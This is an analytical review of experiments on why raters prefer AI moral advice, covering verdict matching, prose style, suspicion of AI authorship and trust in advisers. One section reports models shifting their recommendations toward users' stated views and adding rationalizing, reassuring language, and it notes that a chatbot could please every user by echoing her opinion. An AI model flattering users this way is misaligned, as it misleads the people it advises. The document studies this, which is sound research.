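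A study from Geneva, Paris and Google DeepMind came closer to separating the two kinds of agreement. The preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), reported that people preferred language models' assessments in moral scenarios. The peer-reviewed version, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), narrows this claim to one especially difficult class of moral scenarios.

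The researchers used 60 scenarios that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues had made standard in moral psychology. Some are *non-moral*, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. *Impersonal* moral scenarios involve harm at a distance, as in the trolley problem. *Personal* ones involve direct harm, as in the footbridge dilemma. Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario and wrote a justification. The researchers also gave each scenario 30 times to two old OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They discarded any human or model answer that wasn't a clear yes or no.

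They then showed the answers one at a time to 230 new participants, 90% of them in the United Kingdom, each of whom saw about 46. For each answer, participants said whether a human or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the yes or no, and whether they agreed with the justification. They didn't know who had written each answer, but they knew that some came from an AI, and they earned five cents for each correct guess about authorship. Suspicion of AI authorship could therefore have influenced these ratings more than those in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, where almost nobody suspected a machine.

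The table covers the 153 participants who read the models' original answers. It gives differences in agreement as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference divided by its standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Scenario type | Humans' answers against models' answers | Answers believed human against answers believed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Humans' ahead, 0.58 | Believed human ahead, 0.67 |
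| Impersonal moral | No significant difference, 0.19 | Believed human ahead, 0.31 |
| Personal moral | Models' ahead, 0.49 | Believed human ahead, 0.50 |

The models' lead on personal scenarios came mainly from text-davinci-003 (0.67). For text-davinci-002 it was 0.31 and not significant.

Raters may have favored text-davinci-003 in personal scenarios because they agreed with its verdicts. Garcia and colleagues report that it endorsed the harmful act in these scenarios less often than people did, and it led where its verdicts differed most from the human writers'. If most raters also reject pushing the man, the model would have matched more of them. Raters may also have preferred its reasoning on hard problems. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar, that raters may have found the models' answers to these scenarios more deliberate.

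We can work out how large this advantage could be. Suppose that a share *q* of people say no to a given dilemma, that this holds for writers and raters alike, and that the model says no in a share *r* of its answers. A rater matches a randomly chosen human writer with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², since they must both say no or both say yes. She matches the model with probability *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). Subtracting the first from the second gives

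AI match rate − human match rate = (*r* − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

If 70% of people refuse to push and the model always refuses, the model matches 70% of raters. A human writer matches only 58% on average, because three in ten human writers recommend the push and most raters disagree with them. The model's advantage is therefore 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percentage points. This advantage peaks at 12.5 points, when three-quarters of people refuse. The model does worse than human writers if it leans towards the minority's verdict, as text-davinci-003 would if most people thought pushing was right.

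So a model can win by siding with the majority more reliably than individual people do, even if its reasons are no better than theirs. Developers have some incentive to build such a model. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. The formula applies to Garcia's study because its human writers disagreed with each other. Comparing a model with an ethicist is different from comparing it with 30 survey participants, since Appiah gives one considered verdict per letter and may side with the majority quite often himself.

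The words that predicted agreement and disagreement also fit this explanation. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from a justification's text whether a participant would agree with it. "Murder" predicted agreement, while words like "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement. Someone who writes that the murder of innocents is always wrong almost certainly opposes the push, and someone who writes about saving lives more often supports it. Raters who disagreed may equally have been rejecting the argument that saving five lives justifies killing one or the verdict that usually comes with it.

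Garcia and colleagues asked participants separately whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, which could have distinguished the two. But they averaged the answers, scoring 1 for agreement with both, 0.5 for agreement with one and 0 for neither. This average can hide opposite differences in verdicts and justifications. In a hypothetical case, 80% of raters accept the human writers' verdicts and 60% accept their justifications, while 70% accept the model's verdicts and 70% accept its justifications. Both sources average 0.70, even though more raters accept the model's justifications and fewer accept its verdicts.

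A reanalysis could compare only the justification answers from raters who said they accepted the verdict. If the model's justifications still did better, the cause would have to be its reasons or how it worded them, not the verdict. If its lead disappeared, text-davinci-003 probably led because it answered "no" more often. However, this analysis would rely on stated agreement, which a persuasive justification can change, so raters who accept the model's verdict might differ to begin with from those who accept the human's.

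The same data allow a cleaner comparison that doesn't depend on what raters said about the verdict. For the footbridge case, one could take only the no answers and compare how often raters accepted the justifications written by people and by the model. The researchers shuffled the answers before handing them out, so raters who got a human's no and raters who got the model's no should have had roughly the same mix of prior verdicts. Any remaining difference could not come from match rates. One could then repeat this for the yes answers and for the other scenarios. There might be too few yes answers to compare where text-davinci-003 almost never said yes, but it produced up to 30 answers per scenario, so there should be plenty of no answers.

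### Texts that raters took for a machine's

In all three kinds of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever actually wrote them. They identified the author correctly 64% of the time when the model was text-davinci-002 and 71% of the time when it was text-davinci-003, so they were often wrong. On personal scenarios, they agreed more with the models' answers even though they agreed less with the answers they attributed to a model.

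Garcia and colleagues attribute this to group loyalty. Social psychology experiments have shown that merely sorting people into groups makes them favour their own, and the researchers think "human" and "AI" may work as such groups, especially in moral matters. On this account, raters mark a text down because they believe a machine wrote it.

The influence could just as well run the other way. A rater who reads a justification for killing one patient to save five others may find it repellent and conclude that no human wrote it. Participants did take cost-benefit vocabulary as a sign of AI authorship, although the models in this study were no more utilitarian than the people. If raters attribute verdicts they dislike to machines, their guesses about authorship partly reflect their own verdicts. An analyst who adjusted for those guesses to remove prejudice against AI would also unknowingly remove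 part of the match effect.

Garcia's data can't establish the direction of causation, because the study didn't randomly assign beliefs about authorship. But the experiment by Meincke and colleagues showed that knowing the source changes ratings, so both processes were probably at work in Garcia's study. To the extent that suspecting AI authorship lowers agreement, raters who guess correctly will also underrate the AI in a blind comparison, and its measured lead will be smaller than if they judged only the text.

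### Length and style

If GPT-4 didn't beat the students on verdicts, its prose style may explain its higher ratings. That is the thesis of *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the reply to Aharoni and colleagues that appeared in the same journal, Scientific Reports, in November 2025. Its abstract describes the original experiment but gives no method or result of its own, so the abstract is no evidence for the title's claim. Aharoni's team does not seem to have published an answer.

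The thesis that raters prefer polished sentences competes with the matching hypothesis, because that preference doesn't depend on whether they already shared the conclusion. If true, it would be just as damaging to the claim that AI gives better moral *reasons*.

The original experiment offers some support for it. To make the passages look alike, Aharoni and colleagues capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters, since its first answers were much longer than the students'. They also corrected grammatical slips in both sets, removed phrases like "In my opinion", and varied the line spacing to disguise the remaining differences in length. These changes didn't hide the style. When asked how the human and computer passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. However, they answered after learning that a machine was involved, and the differences they named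 may have little to do with why people preferred one of the passages.

Length alone looks like a weak explanation for GPT-4's lead. GPT-4's answers ran from 331 to 467 characters and the students' from 192 to 560, so at least one student's answer was longer than any of GPT-4's. Testing whether GPT-4's lead grows with the difference in length would show little, because there are only ten pairs.

Participants were slightly better at picking out the machine on the breaches of convention (about 73% correct, against 70% on the moral transgressions), yet GPT-4's lead was smaller there. If raters were rewarding a recognisable AI style, we'd expect GPT-4's lead to be larger where that style was easier to recognise. The two passages on which participants had most trouble spotting the machine were about the dog and the fire, both moral transgressions. The same numbers also fit poorly with the researchers'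 suggestion that GPT-4 gave itself away by being better. But the difference in recognition is only three points, and people can like a style without recognising it as a machine's.

Garcia's study tested style more directly. An answer seemed more like an AI's to participants if it was longer, had no typos or avoided the first person, but none of these features correlated with agreement in the original answers. This is evidence against a simple preference for length or polish, but it is weaker than it seems because the analysis appears to have pooled all the scenarios. The models wrote the longer answers, and participants preferred the models on personal scenarios and the humans on non-moral ones, so a real effect of length in one group could have been cancelled out by the other.

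The researchers also made a "humanized" set of answers. They kept text-davinci-002's verdicts but had text-davinci-003 rewrite its justifications in one or two sentences of under 120 characters, in simple language with an occasional spelling mistake, using real human answers as examples. With 77 new participants, the humanized answers got about as much agreement on personal scenarios as the human ones, and the three sets of answers differed significantly in an overall test. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment.

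That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The humanized answers were adapted from those of text-davinci-002, whose original lead on personal scenarios (0.31) was not significant. Text-davinci-003's answers had a clear lead, but they were not humanized. A significant difference across the three sets could therefore come mostly from the gap between text-davinci-003's original answers and text-davinci-002's rewritten ones, which differ in their verdicts as well as their style. Cutting a justification to 120 characters also removes reasons as well as polish, despite the instruction to keep the same meaning.

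A better experiment would have GPT-4 rewrite the student's argument about the robbery in its own prose, and an undergraduate rewrite GPT-4's argument about rights and the cycle of addiction in hers, while checking that each passage kept its verdict and reasons. Raters would see all four versions. The reply's thesis would be right if they preferred whatever GPT-4 had written up, and wrong if they preferred GPT-4's reasons in either voice. Kumar and colleagues tried the first kind of rewriting when they had a model edit the Reddit replies, but the edits also nearly tripled the replies' length.

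Such an experiment would also need a newer model. Garcia and colleagues point out that language models' moral justifications have improved substantially since GPT-3.5, and they leave open whether their results on detection and on the preference for AI hold for current systems. No later study appears to have repeated either design with a current model.

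## Whether models match lay verdicts more often than ethicists do

Matching raters' verdicts can explain an AI's lead only if the AI matches more raters than the ethicist does. Researchers know a fair amount about how often models side with ordinary people, but much less about how often ethicists do. Nobody seems to have compared Appiah's replies with lay opinion on the letters used in the rating experiments.

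### Models and Reddit commenters

The most detailed comparison on everyday dilemmas, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026), uses posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a parent of two asks whether it is okay to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school, despite being able to afford it. The researchers collected posts from the second half of 2024 and their replies, which give a verdict and a reason. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post neutrally and dropped any retelling that still resembled a forum post. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per dilemma.

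They then asked ten models whether the conduct in each dilemma was acceptable, asking each model as many times as there were human verdicts on that dilemma. For each model, they measured the absolute difference between the share of human verdicts and the share of the model's answers that were "acceptable". If 70% of the human verdicts and 95% of the model's answers were "acceptable", the difference would be 0.25.

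That was also the average gap for the GPT models. Claude models averaged 0.28, and a "council" that pooled answers from all the models had the smallest gap, 0.22. The models came close to the human split when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how people and models allocate donor kidneys, also reports that models were close to people in clear cases but far from them in contested ones.

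Models can match many raters even on contested dilemmas. Suppose 70% of people find some conduct acceptable. The table shows three hypothetical models facing this dilemma.

| Model's answers that say "acceptable" | Gap | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.00 | 58% |
| 40% | 0.30 | 46% |

The model with no gap reproduces human opinion perfectly but matches fewer people than a model that always gives the majority's verdict. The other two models have the same gap, but their match rates differ by 24 points. A model with a large gap can therefore have the highest possible match rate or a poor one.

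Russo and colleagues report the size of the gap but not its direction. They do describe a systematic tendency for models to approximate majority opinion, and if they are right, the failure they criticise would make models better at matching raters. Some of the gap seems to come from models repeating themselves. When the researchers removed most of the randomness from the answers, GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 0.25 to 0.34 and the council's from 0.22 to 0.29. Less randomness shouldn't change which verdict a model favours, but it makes the model give that verdict more consistently. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) also reports that the strongest models it tested agree closely with the majority's labels in ethical cases but give different reasons than people do.

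Reflecting the full spread of opinion may not win over many readers anyway. Russo and colleagues reduced the average gap from 22 to 8 percentage points by giving models samples of the values that people mention on each topic. They then blended several of these perspectives into single answers and showed them to 100 participants alongside ordinary ones. Participants preferred the blended answers 51.6% of the time. (The paper reports this as significant, at *p* = .032, but each participant made five choices, and a simple binomial test on 500 choices would give a *p* of about 0.5.)

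The Reddit data also limit how large an advantage from matching could be. The dataset has about 324 dilemmas at each of five levels of consensus, from near-even splits to near-unanimity. If we take the midpoint of each level, an adviser who always sided with the majority would match about 75% of commenters, while a randomly chosen commenter would match about 67% of the others. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore beat an ordinary commenter by 8 or 9 points, but it would have no advantage over an ethicist who did the same.

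These figures may not apply to the rating experiments. The commenters all come from one English-language forum and judge what somebody did, whereas letters to The Ethicist often ask what to do next. The researchers also made the models choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which rules out the noncommittal answers that models often give otherwise. The models are also old, and the newest is from the same generation as OpenAI's o3-mini.

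### Which dilemmas matter

Two advisers who give the same verdict match the same raters, so their match rates can differ only where they disagree. Advisers are more likely to disagree on questions that divide people, so contested dilemmas matter most. These are probably also the dilemmas people bring to an adviser, since, as Russo and colleagues point out, most people already know that it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler.

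An even split among raters favors neither adviser, though, because an adviser matches half of them whichever side he takes. The ethicist is at a disadvantage when he, but not the AI, takes a position that most raters reject.

Suppose that Appiah contradicted 60% of raters on one of the 20 letters used by Meincke and colleagues, and that GPT-4 sided with them. GPT-4 would match 20 points more raters than Appiah on that letter, which would add 1 point to the difference between their match rates over the whole set. If Appiah contradicted 95% of raters, that letter would add 4.5 points. With the match effect of 1.2 from the invented example, a difference of about 9 points would produce all of GPT-4's blind lead of 0.11. The difference would be that large if Appiah contradicted 95% of raters on two letters, or 60% of them on nine.

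### How far ethicists depart from lay opinion

The best evidence on professional ethicists comes from medicine. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey led by Leah Pierson of Harvard, found that the views of 824 American bioethicists differ from the public's in important ways. Gregg (2024) compares some of the results in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*. About half of each group accepts that clinicians may help patients end their lives. Most bioethicists oppose paying for organs, while half the public supports it. The public would give younger patients priority for ventilators or vaccines, while bioethicists generally want to prevent deaths regardless of age.

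Not all of these differences would lower a bioethicist's match rate. The public is evenly divided on paying for organs, so a bioethicist matches half the public whether they support or oppose it. But the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports that 87% of the bioethicists called abortion ethically permissible. According to Gregg, only 7% of the public say it is always morally acceptable, and another 24% say it is in most cases. The two groups' answers aren't strictly comparable, but a bioethicist who defended abortion in general terms would probably contradict most of the public.

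Pierson told Kusterbeck that years of thinking about these issues may have led bioethicists to different conclusions, or that the field may attract people who already held different views. The bioethicists who responded were mostly white, liberal and highly educated. If background explains the difference, an ethicist should agree more often with raters who resemble him. In the pilot by Meincke and colleagues, academics and clergy did choose GPT-4 slightly less often than paid participants, but too few academics and clergy took part for the difference to mean much.

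We also learn little about advice on trust funds and wedding invitations from questions of medical policy. The evidence on The Ethicist itself is anecdotal. National Review's *An Ethically Questionable ‘Ethicist’ at the New York Times* (2024) notes that people disagree deeply about some of the column's questions, such as one from a woman who had had two abortions and wondered whether she had to tell a pro-life relative. It objects to treating personal autonomy as more important than anything else in ethics.

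Readers who share this objection might well reject some of Appiah's verdicts, but they might reject the AI's for the same reason. Russo and colleagues found that autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that models mentioned and only 5.5% of those that people mentioned. One hostile review isn't enough to show that Appiah relies on autonomy as heavily as his critic suggests. If he does, he and the models could agree with each other more often than either agrees with lay readers, and they would match lay verdicts at similar rates.

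Studies that give philosophers and lay people the same cases usually don't measure how often the two groups reach the same verdict. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a test of whether irrelevant details sway their judgments. On a strict criterion, moral philosophers showed a significant bias in one of the five scenarios and lay people in two. These results don't show how often the groups agreed, which could be on every case or on very few.

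*Discerning What Matters* (2025) comes closer, because its researchers collected answers to moral vignettes from models, non-experts and professional philosophers. They compared the answers on moral skill, as rated by people. If the answers contain clear verdicts, someone could use them to calculate how often the models and the philosophers match the non-experts. No such calculation appears to exist for the letters in the rating experiments, so it is unknown whether the AI or Appiah matches lay verdicts more often.

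### When the user states a view

Raters in these experiments read fixed advice that GPT-4 or Appiah had written without any information about them. A person who consults a chatbot often reveals what she thinks, and the model can adjust its answer to suit her.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, measured this in 48,000 simulated conversations. They used 200 dilemmas, half everyday problems and half situations an AI agent might face, and four models much newer than those in the rating experiments: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scripted user presented a dilemma with one consideration for an action and one against. In some versions, the script had the model ask what the user thought, and the user answered "I think I should" or "I think I should not" do it. Other versions left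 this exchange out. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored every model's final recommendation, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its scores exactly matched human raters' on 86% of a sample.

When users stated a view, three of the four models moved towards it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude didn't move significantly. On the AI-agent dilemmas, it appeared to move away from the view of users who opposed the action, but this was not significant either.

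The 6.5% figure reflects an average shift of 0.13 points in the recommendations, not the share of verdicts that changed. If the whole shift came from clear reversals, from −0.75 to 0.75, about 9% of the recommendations would have flipped. If the model only softened its tone, none would have. The recommendation on a single dilemma could move by as much as 1.5 points, far more than the average. We'd need the number of reversals to know how much stating a view raises the match rate.

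The models also adjusted their reasons. Tennant and colleagues had an AI judge look for "rationalizing" language, meaning reasoning that seeks to justify the user's preferred view. It was more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the reply right after, and the models that shifted most also used more of it. In one conversation, a user on a tight budget says they want to buy cheap goods made in sweatshops for a charity event. Gemini 3.1 Pro explains why the choice makes sense, gives the opposing argument and suggests compromises. Asked again what to do, it says to buy the supplies and adds, "Give yourself some grace." It might have recommended the purchase anyway, but the reassurance seems tailored to someone who has already decided.

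Users can also influence a model without stating a view. When the script presented the two considerations in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one, so a user who puts her preferred argument last might get the answer she wants. Across the experiment, reversing the order changed whether a model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases.

The way people tell their story can affect how closely models match lay verdicts. Russo and colleagues measured how far the distribution of the models' verdicts on the Reddit posts differed from that of the commenters' verdicts. With the original posts, the difference was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster, but over 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the poster. After the researchers rewrote the posts neutrally, the differences were 0.12 and 0.14. The researchers conclude that the models' verdicts had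 favored whoever told the story.

In a rating experiment, taking the letter-writer's side raises the match rate only if raters also sympathise with the writer. Meincke and colleagues may have encouraged that sympathy by asking raters to imagine they had written the letter, but a rater can still think the husband with the secret trust fund is behaving badly. In live use, the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, so a model that favours the writer's side will tend to match her verdict, if she has one.

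Live use also removes the limit that fixed advice places on the match rate. When people split evenly on a dilemma, a columnist who publishes one reply can match only half of them, but a chatbot that told each user what she already thought could match them all. None of the models that Tennant and colleagues tested came close to matching every user on average. But their users were scripts that stated a view once, in conversations of at most five turns, and a real user who dislikes the answer can keep arguing.

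## Experiments on whether agreement raises perceived quality

An AI that agrees with more raters than Appiah does benefits from this only if raters give higher scores to advice that matches their own verdicts. Nobody appears to have measured this effect with advice from an AI and a newspaper ethicist on the same letters. But psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people's attitudes affect their judgments of evidence, and more recent experiments have measured how much people trust someone who shares their verdict on a moral dilemma.

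### Rating studies of the death penalty

The classic experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), and *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes it in detail. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side had the better method overall.

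The students read each study's details along with criticisms of it, then rated how well it had been done and how convincing it was on a scale from −8 to 8.

| Rating | Students in favour | Students against |
|---|---|---|
| Well done, study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Well done, study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Convincing, study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Convincing, study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

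Both groups preferred the study that supported their own side. We can estimate the match effect by taking how much higher each group rated its own side's study than the other study, then averaging the two differences, which cancels out any difference in quality between the studies. The effect is about 2.5 points for how well the study was done and 2.7 points for how convincing it was, on a scale spanning 16 points.

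This result has replicated well. In 2014, Guess and Coppock showed updated versions of the same materials to 118 people online, 50 in favour of the death penalty and 68 against. The same calculation gives match effects of 3.0 and 3.2 points.

The experiment's other famous conclusion, that mixed evidence made both groups more extreme, has held up less well. Lord and colleagues based it on students' own reports of how much their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after the experiment has found this polarization. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), one of the replications Guess and Coppock list, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao make the weaker claim that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

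Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for each side, which the original had not done. People generally moved towards the evidence they read, whatever they had thought before. Among the 121 conservatives, for example, each study that found no deterrent effect lowered belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

So people can give evidence a lower rating and still learn from it, and the same may be true of advice. A reader who gives Appiah 3 out of 7 for telling her to disclose a trust fund might still become more inclined to disclose it.

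Later experiments looked at how people reach these ratings. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had people judge short arguments on issues where the researchers already knew their beliefs. People rated arguments against their beliefs as weaker, spent longer on them and thought of more objections. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found much the same with arguments about gun control and affirmative action, even though they had asked participants to be even-handed. They also reported polarization, which fits poorly with Guess and Coppock's findings.

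If readers of moral advice behave the same way, they will find more faults in a reply they disagree with because they look harder. A long reply with many reasons gives those readers more to criticize, so extra reasons might help mainly with readers who already agree.

### Whether the lower rating is a mistake

Someone who has thought carefully about a question may reasonably find the arguments against her view weaker, so some of this may not be bias. If she has good grounds for believing a conclusion, she also has grounds for suspecting that an argument against it is flawed.

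Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that half of the studies on the question are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. She then reads a study that found no deterrent effect. Given what she believes, a good study is less likely than a bad one to find this, so she should lower the chance that this one is good from 50% to 34%. If the study had found a deterrent effect, she should have raised it to 60%. She can therefore rate a study that agrees with her much higher than one that doesn't without making a mistake in her reasoning.

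By the same calculation, reading the study that found no deterrent effect should lower her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 63%. She would then look much like the participants in the replication, who rated the opposing study lower, and those in the wider experiment, who shifted their views towards the evidence.

A match effect therefore doesn't prove that raters are biased. How much of it is reasonable depends on where the 80% came from, which these experiments did not examine, and on how long the rater has thought about the question. Someone who has held a view on infidelity for years has better grounds for distrusting advice to keep quiet than someone who formed her view a minute ago while reading the letter.

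The defence also doesn't cover every kind of rating. In *My Point Is Valid, Yours Is Not* (2018), Čavojová, Šrol and Adamus asked people whether conclusions about abortion followed logically from their premises. Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments for conclusions they opposed and rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions they liked. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on whether it is true, so even a considered view on abortion doesn't justify these errors.

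Advice columns rarely contain strict proofs, but some of the qualities that raters score are closer than others to logical validity, which doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. A rater who rejects a reply's verdict can consistently call the reply less *correct*, but she can less easily defend calling it less *thoughtful* if she would have admired the same care in a reply she agreed with.

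### Sharing a verdict and giving an admired one

Raters might favour some moral verdicts for reasons unrelated to their own. People may trust someone who refuses to sacrifice an innocent person, even if they would make the sacrifice themselves, because the refusal suggests a decent character. If most raters would also refuse, this preference looks the same as a match effect. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know each rater's verdict and have enough raters on each side of the dilemma.

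Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, used a dilemma about a doctor at a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients. The ventilation system can move the gas into another room, where it will harm one soldier instead. The researchers wrote 32 versions, which varied details such as whether the gas was lethal and whether there were three patients or ten.

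In a series of trust games, participants decided how many of their 10 credits to hand to a partner. Any credits handed over would triple, and the partner could then keep them all or return some. In eight of the games, participants first saw the partner's supposed verdict on the dilemma. They rated how much they trusted the partner from 1 to 5, chose how many credits to hand over, and then gave their own verdict.

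Participants who favoured moving the gas trusted partners who agreed with them 1.22 points more than partners who didn't. Participants who opposed it trusted partners who agreed with them 0.79 points more. If *m* is the effect of sharing the participant's verdict and *k* is the extra trust that anyone gets for choosing to move the gas, then

*m* + *k* = 1.22 and *m* − *k* = 0.79

so *m* is about 1.0 and *k* about 0.2. Sharing the participant's verdict was worth roughly five times as much trust as giving the generally admired one. For credits, the same calculation gives about 2.1 for sharing the verdict and 0.6 for choosing to move the gas.

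This was surprising because earlier studies had mostly found that people trust those who refuse to cause harm, and that participants' own verdicts didn't explain this trust. Bostyn and colleagues think those studies missed the effect for two reasons. Many used dilemmas such as the footbridge, where most people oppose the sacrifice, so someone who refuses usually also agrees with the participant. Some also adjusted only for participants' general attitude to utilitarian judgments, which poorly predicts their verdict on a particular case. In the best-known earlier exception, people trusted those who would kill a wounded soldier to spare him torture, and most people approve of that killing.

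The study used only one basic dilemma, although a smaller pilot found the same pattern in two others, including the footbridge. The researchers excluded a third of the 1,400 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but including them hardly changed the results. A more important weakness is that participants gave their own verdict after rating their partner. Some may have adjusted their verdict to fit the rating, which would inflate *m*.

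Which verdicts raters admire may also depend on what they are asked to rate. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate refusing to cause harm with warmth, and utilitarian verdicts with competence. A utilitarian AI might therefore be rated less trustworthy but more intelligent, even by raters who disagree with it.

These impressions can be wrong. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compared how trustworthy people expected others to be in a trust game with how those others actually behaved. People expected those who had rejected a harmful sacrifice to be more trustworthy than those who had accepted it, but they were no more trustworthy. This comparison is useful because moral ratings of an adviser usually can't be checked against anything.

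### Advisers labelled human or AI

Myers and Everett applied a similar test to moral advice and recorded each participant's verdict before showing the advice. In the first of their two main studies, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding, and said on a seven-point scale what should be done. They then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification from an adviser described as either a human expert or an AI. The utilitarian adviser appealed to the greater good, and the other said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated how trustworthy the adviser was from 1 to 7.

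The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about whether someone should help as many people as possible or someone close to them. In one, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation.

Myers and Everett then adjusted for how closely the advice fitted the participant's earlier verdict. The effects in the table are standardised coefficients.

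| Dilemmas | Participants favouring the utilitarian option | Effect of agreement on trust | Remaining advantage of non-utilitarian advice | Remaining advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect (study 1) | 70.3% | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Harm as a means (study 1) | 42.3% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Harm as a means (study 2) | 45.0% | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Helping strangers or someone close (study 2) | 21.9% | 0.49 | None | 0.29 |

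Agreement predicted trust much better than the type of advice did. In the last row, participants clearly placed more trust in the adviser who put family and neighbours first before the adjustment. This preference disappeared once Myers and Everett held agreement constant, so participants had trusted that adviser because most of them thought the same. An AI's lead over an ethicist would disappear in the same way if it came entirely from raters agreeing with the AI's verdicts.

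In the other three rows, people still trusted the utilitarian adviser slightly less than agreement alone would predict. The first row counts against the suggestion that earlier findings came from dilemmas where most people oppose the sacrifice, because here most participants favoured it. But the remaining effects are small, and the published statistics leave some doubt about them. For the last row, the article reports an *F* value of 74.49 and a *p* of .861 for the type of advice, but an *F* that large would be overwhelmingly significant. Perhaps the *F* values show what the type of advice explains before agreement is added to the model. If so, the evidence for distrust in the other rows may be weaker than it looks. The data are public, so this could be checked.

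The human label kept its advantage in every row. This isn't surprising, because the researchers wrote the advice and gave the same sentences to the "human" and the "AI". Advice under both labels therefore matched raters' prior verdicts equally often, apart from chance, so adjusting for agreement couldn't have removed the difference. Myers and Everett did adjust for prior verdicts, but they tested the effect of the label, not whether advice written by an AI would keep its lead in a blind comparison.

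Their analysis does help with the first section's assumption that a match benefits both advisers equally. Agreement did not matter significantly more for one label than for the other in any of the four analyses. It did seem to matter somewhat less for non-utilitarian advice in the three kinds of dilemma about harm, so people apparently lose less trust in someone they disagree with if he refuses to kill. If an AI and an ethicist tend to give different kinds of verdict, a match might therefore benefit one more than the other, even with blind raters.

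One detail of the procedure could have exaggerated the role of agreement. After participants rated the first adviser, the researchers reminded them whether the advice had matched their own view and asked whether they expected it to match again on another problem. Participants then rated a second adviser with that comparison fresh in their minds.

Myers and Everett's participants expected to agree again with a human adviser they had agreed with, but agreeing with an AI raised that expectation much less. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, also reports that participants often refused to give a robot adviser credit even when its advice agreed with their own thinking. One granted that it probably had decent information but did "not completely trust the moral reasoning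 of the AI system". Blind raters who don't suspect an AI have no reason to discount agreement in this way, so agreement might improve people's view of an AI's advice more in a blind comparison than in everyday use.

Two further studies by Myers and Everett show that agreement can matter much less when people know more about an adviser. Participants saw how several advisers responded to three versions of a dilemma. In the first study, with 189 people, one adviser always refused to smother the baby, while another refused to do it to save five people but accepted it to save a hundred. On average, participants agreed with the two about equally, but they had more trust in the one who always refused. Differences between advisers explained far more of the trust ratings than agreement did. The same was true in the second study, with 377 people and a different dilemma.

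These later studies asked for participants' own verdicts only after they had read the advice, and averaged agreement over three cases, which probably weakened its apparent effect. Even so, they suggest that people infer what an adviser is like partly from whether it shares their verdict, and rely on this less when they have better evidence. Raters who see one reply from an unnamed source can judge that source almost only by the text, but several hundred words of careful advice give them much more evidence than the one-sentence justifications did.

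### Trust across countries, and advice that changes minds

A much larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), involved 6,896 people in 12 countries. According to a news-service summary, people generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. This extends the basic finding well beyond Britain. The result also differs slightly from Myers and Everett's second study, in which endorsing killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers.

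The summary mentions no adjustment for participants' own verdicts, so the preference for non-utilitarian advice could come from agreement with the advice, admiration for people who refuse to cause harm, or both. If most people in a country reject the utilitarian option, the average ratings would look the same under either explanation. To separate the two, the researchers would need to compare ratings from people in the same country who disagree about that option.

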